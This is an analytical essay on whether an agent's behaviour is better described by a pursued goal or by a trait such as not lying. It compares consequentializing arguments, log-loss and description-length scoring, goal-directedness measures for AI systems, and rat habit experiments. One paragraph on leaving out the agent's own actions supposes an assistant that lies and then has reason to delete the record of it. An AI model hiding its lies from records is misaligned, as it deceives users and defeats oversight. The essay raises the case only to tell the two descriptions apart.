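Moral philosophers have had much the same argument about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to construct a counterpart to it, of the kind already described for the Ten Commandments. James Dreier's recipe, quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011), is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the rival theory and count them among the act's consequences. If the theory absolutely forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a consequence so bad that no amount of good can outweigh it. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this can be done for any plausible theory.

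A duty not to lie can be redescribed as maximizing only if the ranking of outcomes varies from person to person. Suppose Ann could tell one lie that would stop Bob and Carol from telling one lie each. Her duty forbids it, so her ranking must place their two lies above her one. Dan can bring about either outcome without lying. He may well prefer the one with fewer lies, which is compatible with Ann's duty. If he does, no single ranking fits both of them. The ranking may also have to change over time, like the preferences of Carlsmith's agent, which cares each day about that day's lies.

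Mark Schroeder doubts that "good relative to Ann" is a coherent idea. Portmore replies by keeping the relative ranking but no longer calling it a ranking of goodness, according to a review of his later book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes that everyone use the same ranking but apply it in the first person, so that each agent ranks outcomes in which "I lie" lowest. These proposals all predict that Ann will not lie, because observers need only the order in which she ranks her options, whatever philosophers call it.

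Brown argues that consequentializing has limits. He defines consequentialism as broadly as he can, treating the outcome of an act as the entire possible world that results. Even so, he finds that it must meet three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance. For each condition, he finds familiar kinds of moral theory that violate it. Agent neutrality excludes the separate rankings for Ann and Dan. A theory that allows moral dilemmas, situations in which every available act is wrong, also fails, because any ranking of a few options has at least one at the top.

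These limits do little to show whether "maximizes utility" predicts anything. A moral theory can condemn every option, but an agent always does something, even if it only stands still. If rankings can vary with the agent, the moment and the history, they are no longer agent-neutral, and the construction with ones and zeros works for every policy.

An absolute ban on lying violates the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Suppose Ann prefers a large gift to a small one but would not accept any risk of lying, however tiny, to get the large one. Continuity requires that some gamble between the large gift and a lie be better than the small gift, but Ann prefers the small gift to every such gamble. No utility function over gifts and lies therefore represents her preferences. Her policy still maximizes a function that assigns one to following it and zero to breaking it.

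Brown raises another objection to consequentializing, which is that a consequentialist theory that copies another theory's verdicts is still a different theory. Similarly, if a man hires someone to paint his red house blue, and the painter builds an identical blue house next door, the first house is still red. Brown tries to answer the objection on behalf of consequentializers by letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximize, much as "phlogiston" once meant whatever burning bodies gave off. Utility in the ones-and-zeros construction is likewise defined as whatever the policy maximizes, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximizes this utility.

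### Leaving out the agent's own actions

One solution is to let utility depend only on states of the world, not on what the agent does to reach them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do this for maximum entropy goal-directedness, their measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), and mention penalizing complex utility functions as the alternative.

With this restriction, the honest assistant can fail to be a maximizer. Suppose a day can end with either one or five customers believing something false. On Monday, only a lie by the assistant would reduce the number from five to one, and it refuses to lie. On Tuesday, a truthful warning would do so, and it gives the warning. Assume the two possible end states are the same on both days and contain no trace of how they came about. If the assistant is maximizing utility, Monday's choice requires that five false beliefs be at least as good as one,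 and Tuesday's requires that one be at least as good as five. The two states must then have equal utility, so the utility function gives no reason for either choice. The description "does not lie, and helps where it honestly can" predicts both. A minimizer of false beliefs would have lied on Monday, so an observer can distinguish the two descriptions by whether the assistant lies that day.

A defender of maximizing might treat the lie as part of the state of the world. Lies leave traces, such as an entry in the assistant's records, and a utility function could reward records without such entries. But this description predicts that an assistant that lied would have a reason to delete the entry afterward, whereas an honest assistant would have no entry to delete. An observer can check which of the two the assistant resembles.

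Restricting utility functions to present states excludes some real preferences about the past. An old man may want never to have been a liar. Suppose two worlds are now alike in every detail, but in one of them he told a lie forty years ago that everyone, including him, has forgotten. He would prefer the world in which he didn't tell it. That preference makes sense, and he may have planned his life around it. Similarly, a climber who wants to have climbed a mountain would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, because being there is not enough for her. The trading program that makes only legal trades is another example. No utility function over present states captures any of these goals. An observer who recognizes only goals about present states will either miss them or attribute to these agents a wish for something they would refuse, such as the helicopter ride.

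### Charging for length

The other repair allows utility functions over actions but penalizes each one by the number of bits needed to write it down. The ones-and-zeros function has to contain the whole policy, since it must specify which actions get a 1. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 yes-or-no choices and its answers follow no pattern. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. The utility function takes the same 1,000 bits plus a few more for the instruction to give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Redescribing a policy this way never shortens the description. "Minimizes the number of false beliefs", by contrast, is short and predicts many different actions once the observer knows what the agent believes. Dennett's criterion for real patterns requires this kind of compression.

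Penalizing length does not exclude every redescription it should. "Utility 1 if the agent tells no lie, 0 otherwise" is about as short as "does not lie", and the two make identical predictions, so watching the assistant longer would not help to choose between them. The length penalty favors the plain rule only slightly, because the rule needs no utility function around it. If a defender of maximizing counts this near-tie in favor of goals, then a trait description can never be preferred, because every short rule has a short utility function of this kind. A fair comparison therefore needs both repairs.

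Penalizing long descriptions also counts against agents whose goals really are complicated. A mother may want specific, different things for each of her four children, which no short phrase covers. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* objects to the assumption that an AI's utility function will be simple, and its author thinks this assumption describes today's language models poorly. The penalty at least applies only once. If the full list of the mother's wishes takes 200 bits more than "wants her children to be rich" but saves half a bit on each choice she makes, it makes up for its extra length after 400 choices. An observer who had seen only fifty choices would still wrongly prefer the short description.

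### A contest that either side can lose

Comparing a goal description with a trait description is informative when the first is a short utility function over states of the world and the second is a short rule about actions. Both must use the same vocabulary and be fixed before anyone sees the behavior they are meant to predict. The utility function also needs an account of what the agent believes, which counts toward its length. "Minimizes the number of false beliefs in the world" and "does not assert falsehoods" meet these conditions. Each is a few words long, and neither is a translation of the other. If the agent told one lie to prevent five others, that would count heavily against the second description.

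The rule "does not lie" predicts nearly everything done by the old man who wants never to have been a liar. But if he really wanted to tell as few lies as possible over his whole life, he might tell one lie today to avoid telling five next year. The rule forbids that lie, and someone trying to minimize the world's false beliefs might not tell it either. "Keeps down the number of his own lies" is therefore a third short description with its own predictions, and it should be compared with the other two even though it concerns his actions.

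## How can the two descriptions be scored against each other?

Each description must assign a probability to every action the agent might take next. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the agent actually took. The loss is 0.11 nats if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The observer adds up each description's losses over a series of actions, and the description with the lower total scores better.

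Both descriptions must allow for some error. If "does not lie" means that a lie has probability zero, a single lie brings an infinite loss. Suppose the honest assistant faces ten situations in which one lie would prevent five others. "Does not assert falsehoods" gives each refusal to lie a probability of 0.95. "Minimizes the number of false beliefs" gives each lie a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for a refusal. If the assistant refuses nine times and lies once, the trait description has a loss of 3.46 nats and the goal description has a loss of 14.71. The difference is 11.25 nats, so the record is about e^11.25, or 77,000, times as probable under the trait description.

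By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies this ratio by their starting odds. Someone who initially thought the goal description 1,000 times as likely should then favor the trait by 77 to 1. The observer can make the starting odds favor shorter descriptions by halving a description's weight for every extra bit needed to state it. The total score is then the description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to record the behavior given that hypothesis.

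### Goals against reaction rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) comes closest to making this comparison. It defines a "device" as a mapping from what a system has observed and done so far to the probabilities of its next output, and an "agent" as a utility function together with a policy that usually picks one of the best actions for it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "starts heating when the room is too cold" and "keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is easier to describe as an agent. It only reacts to the board, but "wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights, so a goal can be the better description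 even when a system does no planning.

The observer does not know which device or which agent to test, so each side enters as a weighted average over many candidates. If M_d is the probability that the average device gives to the record, M_g is the probability that the average agent gives to it, and the two sides start out equally likely, then

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device in this test reacts only to its own last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it, so there are 24 possible contexts and more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The observer learns the rule from the record. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made the same move each time, the average device gives that move probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

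An agent in this test wants to reach one of the four balloons and takes a best step toward it, except when it makes an occasional error. The observer also learns how often these errors happen. If all n steps so far have been best steps, the observer assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next step being one too. The table gives the log losses in nats.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
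|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight run, the agent description scores 6.85 nats higher than the device description, giving it odds of about 944 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Circling favors the device description by about 286 million to 1. For the triangle that turns at walls, a short rule about turning predicts the motion much better than any of the four goals, even though someone might describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. The odds printed for this case are smaller than the two scores imply, but both figures strongly favor the device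 description.

When the triangle wastes thirty steps on the way to the blue balloon, the odds for an agent are about 98,000 to 1, higher than on the straight run. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard the blue balloon is to reach. A goal can therefore be the better description even without near-perfect efficiency.

Reporting only the odds can hide the fact that both descriptions predict worse than chance, as the random walk shows. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have lost 138.63 nats over the 100 steps, less than either description lost. An observer should therefore always include chance as a third description.

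The result for the triangle that changes balloons depends on which agents are included. In the version shown in the table, an agent can drop its goal for another with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent side then loses 30.30 nats, and the odds favor it by about 700 trillion to one. If every agent has to keep one goal throughout, the agent side loses 92.14 nats, and the odds favor the device by about a trillion to one. Allowing changes of goal adds little loss for an agent that never changes its goal, at most the logarithm of t + 1 by step t. An assistant whose goals change with each request needs a similar allowance to be tested fairly as an agent.

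The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in this test can react to a balloon only when it is directly in front of them. Suppose the observer added the rule "takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon". This rule also maps observations to actions, and it predicts the same steps as the goal. The odds, which were 944 to 1, would then depend mostly on the new rule's starting weight. The experiment shows that a goal can beat a family of very simple reaction rules. "Does not assert what it believes to be false" is a much richer rule because it refers to the speaker's beliefs, and a test of an honest assistant would need to compare the goal with a rule of that kind.

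### Goals against chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, that needs no list of devices. Under this measure, an agent is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimizing that function predicts its choices better than random choice does.

Real agents make mistakes, so the measure needs a model of how someone pursues a goal imperfectly. For each level of success an agent could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves it. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, which keeps the model from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, the resulting policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

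π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]).

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d, and the sum runs over every available action d′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the agent almost always takes the best action, and a negative β makes it favor the worst. The measure picks the β that predicts the agent best, and the score is

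average of [ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. If the agent makes several decisions, their scores add up.

In the main example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. These scores are small because they cover one decision. Over a hundred such decisions, the first mouse would score about 19 nats.

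A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative β. The score therefore measures how well the cheese predicts the mouse's movements, whether or not the mouse seems to like cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases can put a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

When the observer has no particular goal in mind, the measure can search a whole class of utility functions and use the highest score. Unlike the average over balloons, this search has no penalty for the number of goals it tries, so a larger class can raise the score but not lower it.

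MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping off a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. To search for unknown goals, they trained a small neural network to assign a utility to each state.

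One experiment added increasing amounts of randomness to a policy that usually made the best move. The score for the true goal was 2.4 with 10% randomness and 0.20 with 50%. The search for unknown goals gave scores of 26.1 and 2.9 at the same levels. Above 70%, all the scores were close to zero, so neither version detected a goal in nearly random behavior.

In the other experiment the agent always played optimally, but the goal covered more and more squares.

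| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal | Best score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Apart from a small rise at four squares, easier goals get lower scores, because more policies achieve them and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The search still finds high scores because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true goal, which its policy was built to achieve. In the first row, the search finds a score below the true goal's because it is only guaranteed to find a lower bound.

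The score's drop from 37.8 for perfect play to 2.4 with 10% randomness looks too steep for such a small change, and the model of error is a likely reason. An agent that follows the formula above rarely makes serious mistakes and often makes minor ones, but the test policy was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. No single β fits that pattern well. An agent can therefore score low because its errors don't match the model, even though it is trying to reach the goal nine times out of ten.

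### Putting a trait in place of chance

MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as measuring the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, so it does not compare the goal with a trait. The trait "walks toward the smell of cheese four times in five" gives the mouse's moves the same probabilities as the goal of getting cheese, so both score 0.19 above chance.

A goal description can predict much better than chance and still predict worse than a trait description. Suppose the honest assistant tells the truth in 100 ordinary decisions and also refuses to lie in all five cases where one lie would prevent several others. The goal description assigns truth a probability of 0.95 in the ordinary cases and 0.05 in the five hard ones. The trait description assigns it 0.95 in every case, and chance assigns it 0.5.

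- Against chance, the goal gains 64.2 nats on the ordinary cases and loses 11.5 on the hard ones, for a net score of 52.7.
- Against the trait, the goal ties on the ordinary cases and loses 14.7 nats on the hard ones, which is odds of about 2.5 million to 1 for the trait.

Both results are correct. The 52.7 nats show only that the assistant's answers are not random. To compare the two descriptions, the observer should subtract the trait's log probability, rather than a random guess's, from the goal's. The observer has to write the trait down as probabilities first, but the rest of the calculation stays the same.

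*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a different baseline but leaves the same gap. It compares ways of generating a policy, such as picking one at random or picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. The score is the probability of the observed policy under one method divided by its probability under the other. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate this ratio on 10,000 small decision problems. The most informative feature was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less. By this measure, the robot that always stays in its starting room would look aimless, even though it is predictable.

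They also fine-tuned a language model on mathematics problems, with feedback on either one random word fragment per answer or every fragment. A classifier could use internal activity to distinguish the resulting models, even on a second set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because feedback on one fragment is meant to resemble a rare reward, but a model trained that way need not plan further ahead than one trained on every fragment.

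Behavior that a goal doesn't explain may follow a trait. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports on a language model that had to reach a goal square in a maze, one step at a time. When a key opened a door on the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In another version, there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still took an optimal step 97.2% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

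"Wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of this behavior and would score far above chance. "Is drawn to keys" predicts many of the remaining steps. An error model that treats all wrong steps alike misses this pull toward keys, so the best description combines a goal with a disposition.

### Variables, languages and beliefs

Every score depends on what the observer decides to measure. If the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. An agent may also get a low score because its goal involves something nobody thought to measure, so they caution that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the agent lacks one.

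MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits what the score can show about the honest assistant. Suppose the assistant can affect its listeners' beliefs only through whether its answers are true, and the observer tries every utility function over the truth of the answers and every one over the beliefs. Then the assistant's score for the truth of its answers is at least as high as its score for its listeners' beliefs. The researchers count this as an advantage because an agent that pursues something next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so observers need not wait. But it means that an assistant that cares only about false beliefs can look at least as devoted to giving true answers. The score for beliefs could be higher only if the assistant had a way to affect them other than through its answers.

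Scores that penalize length depend on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A built-in word for planning shortens descriptions of goals, while built-in words for reactions shorten descriptions of devices. Program lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other, so a description that keeps predicting better will eventually score higher in either language. When the record is short, the result can depend on the choice of language. The 6.85 nats on the straight run are only 9.9 bits, and a language in which the goal took ten more bits to state would cancel them.

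A further difficulty is that a rich enough language includes a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out what to do. The planner and the goal together map observations to actions, so they count as a device. If the planner takes 500 bits, the device description can never score more than about 500 bits worse than the agent description, however long the record grows. The trivial utility function sets a similar limit in the other direction. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, because planning is slow. But agents would then face no penalty for their planning, and almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalizing goals more heavily, for example by doubling the number of bits counted for each one. The factor of two is only an illustration, and a different factor could reverse a close result.

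The observer has even more freedom in choosing the agent's beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) defines a teleo-environment as a world that the agent supposedly believes it is in, together with a signal for success that may occur in that world. The world need not resemble the real one, and the agent's supposed goal is to make success as likely as possible. Every policy without randomness is the only best policy for some teleo-environment. In the simplest construction, the agent believes that doing anything other than what it actually does would make success impossible.

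Adjusting the beliefs attributed to the agent goes further than the trivial utility function in protecting a goal description. Suppose someone says that the honest assistant's goal is to minimize false beliefs, and the assistant then refuses to tell one lie to prevent five. They can reply that the assistant must believe every lie eventually comes out and destroys people's trust in true statements. This reply saves the goal description while the utility function still refers only to states of the world. To prevent this, an observer has to fix the agent's beliefs in advance or penalize unusual ones. The balloon experiment avoided the problem by assuming that the triangle knew the layout of the grid.

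McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents by their behavior, even in principle. They are right to question this if an agent is anything whose behavior is optimal for some goal and some beliefs, because every deterministic system fits that definition.

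The challenge has less force against a comparison of scores, because an observer who penalizes longer descriptions can grant that the strange beliefs fit and still prefer a plain rule. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not determine which of the consistent descriptions is better or more natural, and they suspect that explaining a real agent by the beliefs in their construction will rarely be useful. They look for an answer in the study of agents with limited memory or reasoning power. Such limits also make it harder to decide what counts as an error. A driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit may do best by turning off at random, and scoring that randomness as failure would underrate him.

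### Scores hold for the situations observed

MacDermott and colleagues say that their score applies to the distribution of situations the agent actually encountered. Two policies that agree in almost every situation may still get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the world. A goal may also predict well only because it happened to coincide with the real one. In the maze, an agent that wanted keys would look the same as one that wanted to get through doors, as long as every key opened a door.

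Bellot and colleagues show that predictions can fail even when the observer is certain of the agent's goal. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and always tries to get the best average outcome. It correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on the patients it has seen, 40% of whom have a good outcome with A and 60% with B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

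One causal model that fits all the data implies that A will now work 20% of the time and B 80%. Another model fits the same data exactly and implies 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. The record doesn't show which model the AI has, but it narrows the range of the advantage that the AI could expect from B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. The advantage could still be positive or negative, so the AI could choose either option. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice, and this tends to be easier if the new condition was already common among the observed cases.

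A goal description that had scored perfectly on the old patients might therefore give no firm prediction for the new ones. This does not automatically favor traits, because the trait description "prescribes treatment B" gives a firm prediction that may be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues suggest intervening on the agent's situation to separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

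### Is the measurement objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their variations on the mouse example, the grid contains no cheese, so every walk is an equally good way of seeking it and the mouse's wandering fits the goal perfectly. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so every walk is an optimal way of reaching the black hole. They conclude that the definition counts too much behavior as goal-directed.

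The formula handles these cases better than the definition in words. When every action has the same expected utility, the noisy-optimal policy is random for every value of β, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is zero in the first case, but object that a mouse that wants cheese and one that does not then count as equally goal-directed. That result is right if the score measures evidence, because a mouse that wants cheese in a world without any gives observers no sign of wanting it.

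Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to keep the cheese from other mice. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and they doubt that anyone can write down real goals precisely enough to separate them all. Observers can separate some of them, for instance by offering crackers instead of cheese. The rest will tie, which does no harm until the mouse meets a situation in which the tied goals predict different actions. Traits have the same problem. "Does not lie" and "does not lie to customers" tie as long as the assistant talks only to customers.

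A goal is harder to score when other agents are present. If two mice in one grid compete for a single piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. To calculate the best moves, the observer has to solve a game, and the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' score assumes one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically, which is false for an AI system that negotiates with people. A description such as "walks toward the smell" doesn't require this calculation, so an observer with limited computing power may be able to score the trait but not the goal.

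Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this result covers only raw weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, and recovers from them an approximate map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal. This shows that the network holds information useful for reaching the goal, but not that it wants to reach it.

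Ability also confounds the scores. The model in the maze made more wrong steps when the grid was larger or had more walls, but it would be odd to conclude that it wanted to reach the goal less. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from motivation by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. The evaluators first estimate what the model can do, then compare its performance with the best those abilities would allow. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could in theory handle some of their cases. For example, a stone that craves cheese cannot move toward it, so its failure to move no longer counts against the craving. Traits need the same correction, because an assistant that repeats a falsehood it could not have detected has not been dishonest.

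Part of the objection still stands, because every score measures the fit between a system and a framework that somebody chose. Orseau and colleagues agree, and call their definition of agency relative for this reason. Rajcic and Søgaard do not think the measures are fundamentally misguided, and accept that they may have practical value, provided that people state the assumptions openly and apply the measures only where they are suitable. The observer's preferred description can still score worse than its rival, because once someone has fixed the goals, the rival traits, the supposed beliefs and the language, the agent's behavior determines the result.

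## Which observations separate a way of acting from a pursued outcome?

Most observations of the honest assistant don't separate the two descriptions. Suppose "does not assert falsehoods" (the rule) and "minimizes the number of false beliefs" (the goal) each assign a probability of 99% to what the assistant does in each of 1,000 ordinary cases. Both descriptions then have a total log loss of about 14.5 bits, so these cases favor neither. Now add ten cases in which one lie would prevent several others, and suppose the assistant refuses to lie every time. If the rule assigned each refusal a probability of 99% and the goal assigned it 1%, each refusal adds about 6.6 bits, or log₂(0.99/0.01), more to the goal's loss than to the rule's. Over ten cases the gap is about 66 bits, which multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by about 9 × 10¹⁹.

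Ordinary cases can also produce a misleading gap between the two descriptions, even when both expect the same behavior. If the goal description had given that behavior a probability of 98% instead of 99% in each of the 1,000 cases, it would have fallen 14.6 bits behind, a larger gap than two refusals produce. Wherever the descriptions expect the same act, an observer should have both assign it the same probability.

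The figure of 66 bits also assumes that the ten refusals are independent. Suppose the goal description allows a 1% chance that the assistant thinks every lie will be discovered and do more harm than good. A minimizer with that belief would refuse all ten times. The ten refusals then have a probability of about 0.009 under the goal description and 0.90 under the rule, a ratio of only 100 to 1 in favor of the rule. That is 6.6 bits, about as much evidence as a single refusal provided before, and another hundred refusals of the same kind would add almost nothing. For stronger evidence, the observer needs cases so different that no single belief would lead a minimizer to refuse in all of them, including some in which the assistant has good evidence that nobody will discover the lie.

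### Many means to one end

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's "unity condition" is a standard for when varied behavior supports attributing a goal. Under this condition, an observer may explain behavior by what an animal wants and thinks only if the explanation unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, 1993).

He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but everything it does is one movement in response to one stimulus, so saying that it wants food adds nothing to the description. Another animal has run, swum and climbed after food, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. The only thing these cases share is that the animal could do something to get food and moved in a way that tended to get it. A list of triggers would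 miss this pattern, but an observer who has noticed it can predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, without knowing which movements it will use.

The condition allows for mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes swallows a piece of windblown bark. It might be after flies, or after anything small and dark. Bennett would look at what else it does. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies and took the bark by mistake.

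Bennett also asks why we should expect the animal to dig for food when nobody has seen it dig. Each link between a cue and a movement could be a separate mechanism, so several such links don't by themselves give us reason to expect another. He thinks the expectation is justified if evolution preserved a whole set of mechanisms because they made their owners good at getting food, or if the animal learned from experience which movements bring food. Without a history of this kind, the pattern in its past behavior could be a coincidence. A goal description of a trained assistant needs similar support from how its developers trained it.

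The unity condition rules out simple triggers, but it does not favor goals over traits. The trait "does not assert what it believes to be false" also covers cases that share no stimulus or movement, since the assistant can decline to lie on any subject and in any language. In another of Bennett's examples, a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them in the trees. Evidence that it wants them to hold the belief would have to include occasions when the cry was unlikely to make them climb but likely to make them do something else that suits the presence of a leopard. Similarly, evidence that the assistant has the goal of reducing false beliefs has to include dishonest acts that reduce them, not only honest warnings and corrections, however varied.

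### Making the outcome worthless

An experimenter can also leave an agent's situation unchanged and remove the value of the outcome it is thought to be pursuing, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill.

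The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced no food. If pressing had produced the disgusting food, a rat could have learned during the test to stop. Without food, it could rely only on what it had learned earlier.

If pressing is a habit, set off by the sight of the lever or the box, a new dislike of the food should not change how much the rats press. If the rats press in order to get the food, they should press less once they dislike it. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats that had learned to dislike this food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Nobody could have predicted this result from the earlier lever presses, which fit a habit and a goal equally well.

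With enough practice, rats keep pressing a lever for food that they would now refuse to eat. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response until the outcome no longer matters (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*).

The number of repetitions does not by itself determine whether a behavior becomes a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 pairings of a press with a pellet can be enough to create a habit when rats are free to press throughout a long session. But when pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less after devaluation, even after about 1,054 pairings. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the pellets were. Rats that could earn a pellet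 during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one during only half of the tones did not, even though both groups had the same number of pairings. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is certain.

Bouton also reports that habits depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do. A rat that presses a lever out of habit presses less in a different box, and a change of surroundings can make a habitual action sensitive to its outcome again. So whether a habit or a goal better describes a rat can change with its training and even with the room it is in. This is some evidence that goals predict better than habits in unfamiliar situations, but these habits are narrow. They are tied to particular surroundings in a way that a trait such as not lying is not.

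A rat that keeps pressing a lever may still be pursuing a goal. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar solution and kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. It seems they had to find out that they now disliked it. In the 2005 study, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order to get the solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Some rats became ill straight after drinking it, and others six hours later, too long a delay for the illness to put them off the solution. When both groups were tested without any solution, the rats that had become ill at once performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In a follow-up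 experiment, rats that had tasted the solution again after their illness performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. An observer who tested only the first action, before the rats tasted the solution again, would have mistaken a goal for a habit.

### People who keep responding

The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people, though Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so in 2009. Their participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one until they were tired of it. People who had practiced for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had practiced for one.

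Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a result like this and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. A white rectangle on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Half the students had two trials with each signal, and the rest had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. Students who pressed only to avoid shocks now had no reason to respond to that side's signal, while those who had formed a habit should have kept pressing. Longer training did not produce stronger habits. It also made no difference when a loud noise replaced the shocks, or in two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

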